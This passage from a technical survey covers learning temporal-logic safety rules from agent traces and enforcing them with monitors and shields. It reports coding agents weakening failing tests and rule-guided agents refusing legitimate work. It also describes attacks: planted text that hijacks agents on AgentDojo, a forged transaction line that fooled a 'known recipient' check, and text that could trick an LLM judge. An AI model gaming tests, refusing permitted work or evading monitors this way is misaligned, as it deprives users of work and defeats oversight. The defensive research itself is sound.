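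The theorem does not rule out learning from labelled traces that include both compliant and violating examples. A learner can always guess the first formula in a fixed list of all formulas that fits the labels so far. If every trace eventually appears with its correct label, each wrong formula listed before the first correct one will eventually contradict a label, and the learner will settle on the correct one.

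The theorem also does not apply if the formulas have a fixed maximum size, because there are then only finitely many of them. The learner can always guess one of the strictest formulas that accept every trace seen so far. Each new acceptable trace eliminates the formulas that reject it. Eventually, only formulas that accept every acceptable trace remain. The correct formula is the strictest of these, so the learner guesses it. But the learner cannot determine when this has happened, and the method fails if the correct formula exceeds the maximum size.

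Gold's theorem concerns exact identification under every possible order of traces, so a learner may still find a rule that is probably almost right on randomly drawn traces.

### The strictest formula within a size limit

Given positive traces and a size limit n, Roy and colleagues look for a formula of size at most n that accepts all the traces. No other formula that meets these conditions may be strictly stronger than the chosen one. A formula is strictly stronger than another if it accepts only some of the traces that the other accepts. The size limit prevents the formula from memorising the traces, and the preference for stronger formulas avoids the trivial answer `true`, which accepts every trace.

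The simpler of their two algorithms for LTLf generates its own negative traces. It starts with a formula that accepts everything and repeats these steps:

1. A solver proposes a new formula within the limit that accepts all positive traces and rejects all negative traces generated so far.
2. If the new formula is equivalent to the current one, the algorithm discards it.
3. If the new formula is strictly stronger, it replaces the current one. The algorithm adds a negative trace that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects.
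4. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the current formula and adds a negative trace that only the new formula accepts.

The algorithm stops when the solver finds no further formula. The generated traces count as negative only because they help the search find a stricter formula, and nobody has judged them to be unsafe.

For the three positive backup traces and a limit of three nodes, one valid answer is `b U r`, which requires a read with nothing but backups before it. No other formula within the limit that fits the traces is strictly stronger. Yet `b U r` accepts the violation r d and rejects the harmless run b d. Another valid answer, `X! not d`, accepts the violation d b. A higher limit allows the supervisor's rule, but also formulas that follow the sample more closely.

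Roy and colleagues tested the method on 12 common temporal patterns, with 10,000 positive traces for each. The simpler algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the original for three of the 12. A second algorithm, which also uses the solver to search for a trace that separates the two formulas, found one for five and was much faster. In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted some traces that the original forbids. The second algorithm loses its theoretical guarantee in practice because the solver considers only short separating traces.

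They also mined 10,000 traces of a simulated drone. One result was "either the drone always glides, or it never glides", and another was that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. Both describe how the drone flew, but it isn't obvious that a drone must fly that way.

### Description length and the cost of alternatives

A size limit is hard to choose in advance. Göbl (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, avoids it with the minimum description length principle. The best formula minimises

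`L(formula) + L(traces given the formula)`

where L is the length of a description in bits. A complicated formula makes the first term large, and a permissive formula makes the second term large, because it leaves many possible traces to choose from.

For example, the events r, b and d can form 27 three-step traces, 14 of which obey the backup rule. Specifying one trace takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits under `true` and log₂ 14 ≈ 3.81 bits under the rule, a saving of about 0.95 bits per trace. If the rule takes 15 more bits to write down than `true`, it gives the shorter total description after 16 traces.

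But the habit "no delete before a read" is as short as the backup rule and also allows 14 of the 27 traces, so the two rules tie on description length if the agent always reads and makes a backup before deleting. Description length measures how well a rule summarises the traces, and a habit can summarise them as well as a requirement does.

Göbl's method recovered a range of safety and liveness properties from 50 traces each, and needed 1,000 to recover the whole benchmark. Roy and colleagues used 10,000, but the comparison is loose because Göbl's method ranks a sampled set of formulas instead of searching all formulas up to a given size.

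Demonstrations can provide stronger evidence if the demonstrator tries to minimize something, such as time or effort. Chou, Ozay and Berenson learn formulas from demonstrations on this assumption, while allowing for demonstrators who are not perfectly efficient. If a person who wants to finish quickly still makes a backup before every delete, deleting immediately is probably forbidden. The faster option that the person avoided then serves as a negative trace. But the inference depends on knowing what the person is trying to minimize. An efficient person who reads a file before deleting it may seem to be following a rule when they were just curious about its contents.

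Kasenberg and Scheutz look for formulas that distinguish demonstrations from random runs of the same system. Roy and colleagues note that generating the random runs requires a model of the system. The random runs also show only what an agent acting at random would do, which may be safe.

### How many safe traces are enough to limit false blocks?

Even without examples of violations, a miner can limit how often its rules block safe behaviour. With a vocabulary of 40 events, a template with two blanks, such as "x precedes y", has 40 × 39 = 1,560 instances if the two events must differ.

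Call an instance bad if it fails on at least 1% of safe traces. The probability that a given bad instance holds on all of m independent safe traces is at most 0.99^m, which is less than e^(−0.01m). The probability that at least one bad instance survives is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, and therefore less than 1,560 × e^(−0.01m). To keep this below 5%, it is enough that

`m ≥ (ln 1560 + ln 20) / 0.01 ≈ 1034.8`

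With 1,035 independent safe traces, we can be 95% confident that every rule that held on all of them fails on fewer than 1% of new safe traces. This bound applies only to rules that hold on every trace, as Texada requires by default.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) proves the corresponding bound for a single rule fixed in advance, which needs only 300 traces. The number of candidates has little effect because the bound grows with its logarithm. Adding a third blank raises the number of instances to 59,280 but the number of traces only to 1,399. The permitted failure rate has a larger effect, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% would take 10,349 traces for the two-blank template.

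The 1% limit applies to each rule separately. If a user enforces 20 surviving rules, together they could block almost 20% of safe traces. The limit also holds only if new traces come from the same distribution as the old ones, which may no longer be true after enforcement begins.

The bound does not limit how many violations a rule misses. A rule that blocks nothing holds on every safe trace but also lets through every violation. To show with the same confidence that one fixed rule misses fewer than 1% of violations, a user would need to test it on about 300 independent violations, and it would have to catch them all.

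### Wrong labels

When labels are available, some may be wrong. An exact learner has to fit these too, which can lead to a large formula or no answer in the available time. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, therefore allow some errors. Their loss is the share of traces that a formula misclassifies:

`loss = (rejected positive traces + accepted negative traces) / all traces`

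The learner looks for the smallest formula whose loss is at most a threshold κ. It uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard constraint but can violate soft constraints, which have weights. The hard constraints ensure that the formula is well formed and that the solver evaluates it correctly on each trace. The soft constraints require the formula to give each trace its recorded label. The learner starts with formulas of size one and increases the size step by step. At each size, the solver maximises the total weight of the satisfied soft constraints, and the learner stops when the loss is at most κ.

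Gaglione and colleagues compared this learner with Flie, the exact SAT-based learner, on 148 samples with up to 1,000 traces each. They then randomly flipped up to 5% of the labels in each sample and reran the learners, with a limit of 15 minutes per run.

| Learner | Permitted loss κ | Timeouts, original labels | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average formula size, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
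| Flie | 0 | 36 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT | 0.001 | 47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT | 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT | 0.10 | 26 | 40 | 2.54 |

Tolerating errors clearly helps the learner finish. A variant that builds a decision tree out of small formulas cut the timeouts on flipped labels to 38, but its trees correspond to formulas with 57 nodes on average. The comparison does not measure how often a learner recovered the original formula. A learner that is allowed to ignore 10% of the traces can stop before it finds the full rule, even if all the labels are correct, so a small formula may be incomplete.

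Tolerating some misclassification is dangerous when violations are rare. Suppose a log has 99 safe traces and one accident. The formula `true` misclassifies only the accident, so its loss is 0.01. With a tolerance of κ = 0.05, the learner may return `true` and treat the accident as noise. Gaglione and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a learner given one positive trace and 99 negative ones can return `false` if it needs to classify only 90% correctly.

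They fix this for their decision trees by giving each class half of the total weight. Accepting the only accident would then add 0.5 to the weighted error, far above the threshold. The same framework would also let a user make the labels of known accidents hard constraints, so that the learner could make errors only on safe traces. Both remedies make a safe trace mislabelled as an accident more damaging, since the learner would have to forbid it. When a log contains few accidents, it is probably worth having a person check each one before mining.

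### Wrong steps in a trace

A label can be correct while the trace is wrong, for instance because a logger failed to record a backup. To handle such errors, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) groups each recorded trace with all traces of the same length that differ from it in at most k truth values. A solver then looks for a small formula that agrees with the recorded label on at least one trace in each group, although the method can also allow a share of the groups to fail this condition.

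Suppose a supervisor has labelled a run acceptable, and its log contains a read, a step with no recorded event, and a delete. With k = 1, the group includes r b d (read, backup, delete), so the learner can keep the backup rule by treating the unrecorded step as a backup that the logger missed.

This freedom can also make the data almost useless. If any one truth value in each trace may be wrong, the formula `d`, "the first step is a delete", fits all five backup traces. For each positive trace, the learner can treat a delete at step 1 as missing from the log. N1 = r d already violates the formula, and for N2 = d b the learner can treat the recorded delete as an error. Users of the method need to know which parts of a log are unreliable, and trust the rest.

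Fahim and colleagues first tested the method on an air-conditioning controller. The correct rule was "if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of four tests, the method returned "if the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. The method took between 6.5 and 73.1 seconds, while a MaxSAT learner with the same user constraints took at most 2.3 seconds.

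Fahim and colleagues then tested six common patterns. The method often recovered part of the structure, but never the exact formula. For the safety rule "x never happens", it returned "x does not happen at the first step". The standard MaxSAT learner did worse and returned "x always happens". They describe their results as preliminary and do not yet have a numerical measure of how close the learned formulas are to the correct ones.

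### Asking a person about the right traces

A person can label a hypothetical violation without anyone having to cause it. The active learner by Roy and Huang uses such labels to choose between candidate rules. It starts with some labelled traces and lists the formulas that fit them, up to a size limit. It then finds a trace that its current hypothesis and a rival formula classify differently, and a teacher labels that trace as acceptable or not. Either label eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent and the learner discards the rival without needing a label.

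In the backup example, a single question about b d would decide between "no delete before a backup" and "no delete before a read". A question about r r d would eliminate "no delete in the first two steps". The teacher never has to read a formula or, as the L* algorithm requires, check a whole automaton for errors.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. For the other 16, which concerned simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service, it could ask only about sequences that were possible there. Each run of the learner began with ten labelled traces.

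| Setting | Runs | Correct | Average further questions | Average total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of events | 100 | 100 | 6.2 | 16.2 |
| Simulated environments | 80 | 80 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

In the environments, a learned formula counts as correct if it agrees with the target on every possible run. For the largest targets, with seven nodes, the learner needed 20.9 labels on average and never more than 32, although it generated up to 5.1 million formulas. So few labels are enough because one label can eliminate a large share of the candidates. Computation limits the learner more than the number of labels does. Raising the size limit from eight to nine nodes increased the time from about 8 seconds to about 70 in one test, and memory use rose to 3.4 gigabytes.

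The learner succeeded every time because it compared its hypothesis with all remaining rivals. When it stopped after finding no useful question among the first three rivals, it was right in only 92 of the 100 unrestricted runs and 40 of the 80 environment runs. Across four ways of ordering the rivals, stopping early produced 135 wrong hypotheses in the environments, and testing each on 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The other 114 disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. A rule can therefore pass a statistical test like the one above and still be wrong about a rare event, such as an accident.

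The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the learner used hints to restrict its search, correct ones reduced the total number of labels by up to 16%, but incorrect ones lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Incorrect hints did no harm when the learner used hints only to decide which rivals to compare first.

Gupta and colleagues rely more on explanations. In their tool, Janaka, a language model drafts formulas from traces and a written explanation, and a solver repairs the drafts that fit the traces badly. In one example, the explanation began "It is always the case that", but ChatGPT 4.0 wrote a formula beginning with "eventually". The repaired formula began with "always". Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies.

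Roy and Huang have not yet tested their learner with people. Their simulated teacher never makes a mistake, and they set the size limit in each test only one node above the target's size, which a real user would not know. A mistaken answer could permanently eliminate the correct formula, because the learner removes every formula that contradicts an answer.

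## Where do the atomic propositions come from?

A miner works only from the labels, so the choice of atomic propositions limits what it can learn, however many traces it has. A safe run and an unsafe run can have identical labels if there are too few propositions, but adding too many makes the miner more likely to find rules that hold only by chance. People still choose most vocabularies by hand, although several recent systems automate part of the work.

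### When a safe and an unsafe run get the same labels

Suppose an agent's log records each tool call but not its result. The labelling function can then mark "the agent called the backup tool" (b) and "the agent deleted the file" (d), but not "the backup succeeded" (s). Two runs show the problem:

| What happened | Labels without s | Labels with s |
|---|---|---|
| The backup succeeds, then the agent deletes the file | {b} {d} | {b, s} {d} |
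| The backup fails because the disk is full, then the agent deletes the file | {b} {d} | {b} {d} |

Without s, no rule can accept the first run and reject the second. An automaton starts in the same state for both runs and reads the same labels, so it ends in the same state. A formula's value at a step depends only on the labels at that step and the values of its subformulas, so it is also the same for both. Neither more traces nor a more expressive logic over the same labels would help. With s, the rule is `not((not s) U d)`, or "no delete before a successful backup".

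Neider and Gavran's construction always finds a separating formula as long as no trace is labelled both safe and unsafe, but here the trace {b} {d} has both labels. If 100 runs produced this trace and five of them were unsafe, every rule would misclassify at least five runs. A learner that tolerates 5% errors would still return a rule and count the five failed backups as labelling mistakes. Searching the sample for identical traces with opposite labels before mining is therefore worthwhile, because each such pair means that either a label is wrong or the vocabulary lacks a proposition that would distinguish the two runs.

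For reinforcement learning, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a labelling function that takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a set of propositions. These labels must contain enough information to determine the agent's reward and whether the episode is over, but can leave out everything else. In one task, a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office, so the labels need to show when it reaches the coffee machine and the office but not its route between them. Likewise, the labels for a safety rule must contain enough information to determine whether a run is acceptable.

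### Why not record everything?

A larger vocabulary makes coincidences more likely. Suppose a sample has five positive and five negative traces, and the vocabulary includes 1,000 irrelevant propositions. Each is true at the first step of a trace with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The probability that a given one is true on exactly the positive traces is 1/2^10, or 1/1,024. The probability that at least one of them is true on exactly those traces is

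`1 - (1 - 1/1024)^1000 ≈ 0.62`

Such a proposition is a formula of size one, so a learner that looks for the smallest formula would return it instead of the backup rule. With 20 traces instead of ten, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Only about one more trace is needed to offset a doubling in the number of irrelevant propositions, but longer formulas offer many more chances for a coincidence. The search also grows, since a template with two blanks has 999,000 candidates when there are 1,000 events.

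Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, took logs of simple computer games, wrote every number in binary and made each bit a proposition. This vocabulary keeps all the information in the log, so different runs never become identical. But the miner returned formulas such as "bit 1 of the player's x-coordinate is eventually true", which separated the two kinds of trace in the sample but had little to do with the game. In a taxi game, the search timed out once the sample had 12 traces of each kind.

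### Vocabularies written by hand

In reinforcement learning, much of this work uses reward machines, which are automata that read propositions and output rewards. Someone has to write the labelling function that produces these propositions for each environment and task. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that this function should be general enough to support many tasks in an environment but specific enough for the task at hand. Its designer must therefore either keep extending it or anticipate every task.

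Some systems generate part of the vocabulary from fixed rules. In one experiment in *LogicGuard* (2025), a system that checks the plans of a simulated household robot, people wrote the propositions describing the goal. A program then added others for the actions and observations it detected, such as one for each object in the robot's hand. *AutoSpec*, which learns safety rules for language-model agents, uses a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain.

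For agents that use tools, tool names are the easiest source of atomic propositions. Cho and colleagues wrote separate conversion rules for each of their datasets. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one list of keywords for several benchmarks. For example, a tool counts as destructive if its name contains "delete", "remove", "cancel" or a similar word. Compared with hand-made labels for 54 tool names, the keyword classes had 90% precision and 84% recall.

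Small errors in such a list can affect how many attacks the rules detect. Kekatos and colleagues used "ack" to recognise acknowledgements, but it also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Their keywords also misclassified some tools that only read data. Fixing both errors, without changing the rules, raised the share of successful attacks the rules detected on one benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%.

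### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A vocabulary can contain the right propositions and still fail if the labelling function often labels them incorrectly. Parac and colleagues tested this with simulated sensors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In the hardest of their three office tasks, a robot had to visit four locations in order. A learner that assumed perfect labels did well without noise but failed to converge when only the sensor for the first location was noisy.

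Their method, Prob-IRM, uses the probability that each event occurred and gives more weight to traces with little uncertainty. It solved the task at 90% accuracy and did worse at 80%. At 80% accuracy, performance was high with up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Longer tasks leave fewer error-free traces to learn from.

When several sensors were noisy, the learned reward machine did better than a correct one written by hand. False detections could move the correct machine to its final state before the robot had done anything, which ended the episode early. The learned machine was slower to reach that state.

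Safety rules about the past have a similar weakness, because one false label can have a lasting effect. Suppose the labelling function wrongly reports a successful backup in 1% of steps. After 50 steps without a backup, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. After a false report, the rule "no delete before a successful backup" would allow every later delete.

### Building propositions from typed data

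A learner can construct the propositions itself from the raw values in the log, which reduces the handwork. Krug and Neider do this with templates such as `x ≥ b1 and x < b2`. The learner starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the agent receives. When they differ, the learner adds the run to its counterexamples. A solver then looks for the machine with the fewest states that fits every counterexample, and chooses the bounds b1 and b2 at the same time.

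In their experiments, this worked as well as existing methods that need a labelling function. The user still has to choose the template's form and the number of conditions per state. Ranges suit coordinates and sensor readings. A range could express "at least 5 GB of disk space is free", but not "the backup tool returned an error message".

*Mining Beyond the Bools* goes further and looks for functions that explain how the values change. Each step of a log is a list of variables with their values, such as the coordinates of a player, a goal and some obstacles. The method has four stages:

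1. For every change in a variable, a program-synthesis solver proposes a function that produces the new value from earlier ones. If x goes from 1 to 2, the solver may propose `x + 1`, but it may also propose `x - x + 2`, which always gives 2.
2. The method merges changes that a single function can explain. If x also goes from 2 to 3, only `x + 1` fits both changes. If a merge fails, the method tries other variables as inputs.
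3. When several functions explain the same change, the method chooses the one that most often explains changes in that variable across all the logs.
4. The method also compares all variables of the same type at every step, for example with "equal to" and "less than". These comparisons and the chosen functions become the atomic propositions.

The set-cover learner Bolt then looks for one formula that must always hold and another that must eventually hold. The first can use only "next" and operators such as "and", "or" and "not" inside the "always".

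The method recovered unusual functions in a modified game, where moving right changed x to 2x + 1 and moving up changed y to y + 2. It also learned the taxi game's goal of reaching the passenger and then the destination from 24 traces. The best imitation learner won only 31 of 50 taxi games after 1,000 demonstrations on randomly varied boards.

The game CliffWalking shows how comparisons can mislead. The player has to walk around a cliff between the start and the goal, both on the bottom row. Kouteili and colleagues first mined logs from a single board with a cliff one row high. The miner had no constant for zero, but the goal's y-coordinate was always zero, so the learned rule compared the player's x-coordinate with the goal's y-coordinate. The rule amounts to "on the bottom row, the player may only be in the first column or at the goal". That is correct for this board, but the resulting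 controller won only 17 of 50 games on boards with other sizes and cliff heights.

With logs from varied boards, the miner found a rule that uses "y is less than the height of the cliff", and the controller won all 50 games. This worked because someone had decided to record the height of the cliff as a variable in the logs.

Ten coordinates allow 45 equality comparisons and 90 "less than" comparisons, most of them meaningless. Comparing variables only with each other can also miss important constants. For example, a blackjack player may stop drawing cards at 17 or above. Kouteili and colleagues had to add the number 17 to the traces because the miner cannot infer such thresholds by itself.

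For the backup rule, this approach could supply a proposition that the file about to be deleted is the one last backed up, which "backup" and "delete" don't express. An equality comparison can check this only if the log records both files in the same step, because comparisons use values from a single step. A log that records only the file in the current call isn't enough. The method therefore reduces the work of writing propositions but makes the choice of variables more important. It also needs positive and negative labels.

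### Letting a language model invent the categories

Agent logs often consist of shell commands and free text, for which functions over numbers are of little use. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model invent the atomic propositions. (This is not the constraint-based formula learner of the same name.) The logs in this paper come from an agent that tries to gain administrator access to deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs per machine.

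The abstraction has three stages. First, the model reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their outputs. An output category combines how useful the output is with what it concerns, as in `EXPLOITABLE_FILE`. Second, the model merges categories with similar meanings. Third, it rereads each run and assigns every step a pair of categories from the final list.

The system automatically checks only the format of the labels, and it queries the model again if the answer is malformed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no comparison with labels made by people. As indirect evidence, they built an automaton from the labelled runs and used it to give a smaller model one hint at a time, which raised that model's successes from 1 to 23 in 60 runs. The categories therefore kept some useful information about how to attack these machines. However, the system also stored the commands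 behind each category, which could make a hint helpful even if some of the labels were wrong.

Merging is the riskiest stage for safety rules. "Backup started" and "backup verified" have similar meanings, and merging them would recreate the failed-backup problem. A simple safeguard would be to undo any merge that makes a positive and a negative trace identical. This requires labelled traces, and it protects only the distinctions needed to tell a positive trace from a negative one in the sample.

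### Learning the symbols and the automaton together

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn everything from raw observations and rewards. A neural network takes an observation, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed number of symbols. A table for each symbol contains the probabilities of moving from one automaton state to another, and a further table contains the reward for each state. At each step, the model updates the probability of being in each state:

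`q_t = p_1 (q_(t-1) T_1) + ... + p_k (q_(t-1) T_k)`

Here `q_t` lists the state probabilities at step t, `p_j` is the probability of symbol j, and `T_j` is that symbol's table. Suppose the automaton is certainly in the state "no backup yet", a backup would move it to "backup made", and a read would leave it where it is. If the network assigns 0.9 to "backup" and 0.1 to "read", the automaton is then in "backup made" with probability 0.9. Because this update is ordinary arithmetic, training can adjust the network and the tables together until the predicted rewards match the observed ones.

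Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks in which an agent had to visit certain items, sometimes in a fixed order, and sometimes had to avoid others. The agent received either its coordinates or a picture of the grid. In most cases it earned more reward than an agent with a recurrent neural network, a standard way to give an agent memory. The advantage was largest in tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward for touching such an item, which makes the cause easy to identify.

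The user still chooses the number of symbols and states. The number of states mattered little in their tests, where 5 and 30 states gave similar rewards. They always set the number of symbols to the correct value, five, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real tasks.

Learning safety rules this way faces two further obstacles. The learned symbols have no names, so a reviewer who reads "symbol 4 must never come before symbol 2" still has to work out what the symbols mean. The method also needs a reward that depends on the rule. It can learn that deleting without a successful backup is bad only if doing so is penalised, and whoever provides the penalty must already be able to recognise the violation.

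### Leaving conditions in ordinary language

Some conditions, such as "the email accurately summarises the document", are hard to write as code. Several systems leave them in ordinary language and use a language model to judge whether they hold. *Lean4Agent* (2026), a tool for verifying agent workflows, checks conditions formally where possible, uses Python programs for some of the others, and uses a language model only for those defined solely in ordinary language.

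Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use model judges in a similarly limited role. In their system, a language model writes a policy from the user's request, without learning from traces. If the user asks the agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice, ordinary code checks that the agent has read the file and that the email goes to Alice. A model judge sees only the file and the email, and decides whether the summary is accurate.

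Text in the document could trick the judge into returning yes, but the coded conditions would still apply. To measure how much protection those conditions provide on their own, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and that every judge returned yes. The policies still ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to hijack an agent.

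Judges can also block legitimate actions. One rejected an update to a "standing order" for rent because the test environment had stored it as a one-time payment. Coded conditions also block legitimate actions, as when one policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel" but the database contained "London Luxury".

Asking a model to judge a whole temporal rule works less well. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested models on long lists of events described in sentences. Accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules to check grew. More propositions per step also made smaller models less accurate, but the strongest models still did well when the formula was simple. It therefore makes sense to ask a model only about single steps and have a formal monitor check the order of events.

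In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) learn rules from traces but leave them entirely in ordinary language. They derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents, each with a faulty action that a person had reviewed. Each rule specifies when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. One rule prohibits weakening a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. The agent's own model reads the relevant rules and decides whether they apply.

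They tested the rules on 100 new tasks, each with a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, and ran every task three times with and without the rules. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of successfully completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. These large improvements required no formal propositions. But the rules are only instructions in the prompt, so nothing stops an agent that misreads or ignores them. The main side effect was that the agent sometimes refused legitimate work.

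### What existing agent logs record

The study by Kekatos and colleagues shows how much depends on what the log contains. They wrote five general rules by hand and replayed recorded runs through a formal monitor, without running any agent. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, sending money or sharing data. Their logic has variables and time limits, which make it considerably more expressive than LTLf.

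The runs came mainly from AgentDojo and STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs.

The temporal part of the rules contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "no transfer before an approval" has the same effect there as "no transfer". A list of risky tools would have given the same verdicts. Only six of the STAC attacks contain an approval, and those labels are doubtful. In one, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The rule allowed the deletion because the tool's name contains "confirm", which does not show that a person agreed to anything.

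Better labelling could not recover the missing approvals in AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start of each run and has no later chance to approve an action. Kekatos and colleagues compared AgentDojo with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent has to ask the user before it changes anything. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before a change. Approvals can therefore be recorded, provided the benchmark gives the user a chance to approve.

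Two runs from the AgentDojo banking tasks have identical traces if tool names are the only propositions. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier the user has dealt with before, and in the other it goes to an account that appears only in an attacker's email.

Kekatos and colleagues added the proposition "this recipient appeared in earlier account data" and changed the rule to forbid transfers to unknown recipients. On the banking tasks, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell in 700 harmless banking runs by a range of models. A similar rule for email recipients gave a smaller improvement.

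None of the benchmarks records real times either, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues propose recording 12 items for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval and the state before and after the action. This would make more rules testable, but it would not help detect harm that lies in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, a benchmark with many cases of bad advice and privacy leaks, the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

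An attacker may also be able to manipulate the propositions. The first version of "known recipient" accepted any account number that appeared in the format of a transaction record. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in that format, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the labelling function to accept a recipient only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had made. This made the planted line ineffective, but the new version would still fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or compromise the tool behind it.

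Without the planted line, the two versions flagged the same number of attacks and the same number of harmless runs. A miner could therefore learn an equally good rule from either, and the traces would not show that one version is easy to fool.

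## How does a temporal rule constrain a learned policy?

A mined rule has no effect on an agent until a program applies it. The strictest way to apply it is with a shield, which blocks or replaces any action after which a violation could no longer be prevented. Other methods use the rule during training, which makes violations rarer but still possible.

### From the rule to an automaton

The two-state automaton for the backup rule needs a third state, "violated", which a run enters when it breaks the rule. The table shows which state each action leads to.

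| Current state | Read | Back up | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup yet | no backup yet | backup done | **violated** |
| Backup done | backup done | backup done | backup done |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

A simple blocker tracks the current state and blocks any action that would lead to "violated". It blocks a delete in the state "no backup yet" and allows everything else. If the agent reads and then tries to delete, the blocker allows the read and blocks the delete. The state remains "no backup yet" because the delete never happened.

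A monitor that only blocks actions can enforce only safety properties, a general result of Schneider's that *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites. Under a liveness property such as `F b`, "the agent eventually makes a backup", there is never an action that the monitor must block, and blocking other actions would not make the agent back anything up.

A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. For the rule "make a backup within the first ten steps", any ten steps without a backup form a bad prefix. If there is no backup after nine steps, a blocker could refuse every action except a backup at step ten. But if the disk is full by then, no available action satisfies the rule, and the blocker should have intervened earlier.

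### When checking the next action is too late

Suppose the agent gets another tool that schedules a clean-up. Once the agent uses it, the system may delete the file at any time, possibly before the agent's next step, and the agent cannot cancel the deletion. The simple blocker allows the agent to schedule the clean-up because scheduling is not itself a deletion. If the clean-up runs immediately, the file is lost without a backup, and the blocker cannot prevent this because the agent never requests a deletion itself.

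A shield avoids this by planning ahead, for which it needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in three steps:

1. They describe the environment as an automaton that reads the agent's actions and the resulting observations. It can be coarse, but it must allow everything that could really happen.
2. They combine it with the rule's automaton and treat the result as a game. At each step the environment picks an observation and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton reaches "violated".
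3. They find the *winning region*, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the run in this region.

The third step works backwards from the violated states. The algorithm adds every state from which the environment can force the run into the set collected so far, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. For the clean-up example, the result is:

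| State | In the winning region? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No backup, nothing scheduled | yes | the agent can keep reading or make a backup |
| No backup, clean-up scheduled | no | the system may delete the file before the agent acts |
| Backup done | yes | later deletes obey the rule |
| Violated | no | the agent has already lost |

Until there is a backup, the shield blocks both deleting the file and scheduling a clean-up.

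Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. If the controller opens it at 95 litres, the level is at most 97 litres after one second and 99 after two. In the third second the tank may overflow, but closing the valve early would break the three-second rule. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. The combined game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

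A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of allowed actions, or after the policy and replace unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works with a policy that was trained without a shield. But a policy trained with such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In a driving simulation, the learner without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster. A shield also prevented violations in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The policy's only input was the screen, but the shield took the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. Its labels were therefore always correct, which is hard to achieve outside a simulator.

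### What the guarantee assumes

A shield works because it allows only actions that keep the run in the winning region. From any state in that region, whatever the environment does, at least one such action exists. A run that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, so it never reaches a violation and never runs out of allowed actions.

If the run starts outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee that the rule holds. Someone then has to weaken the rule or change the environment, for example by making scheduled clean-ups cancellable.

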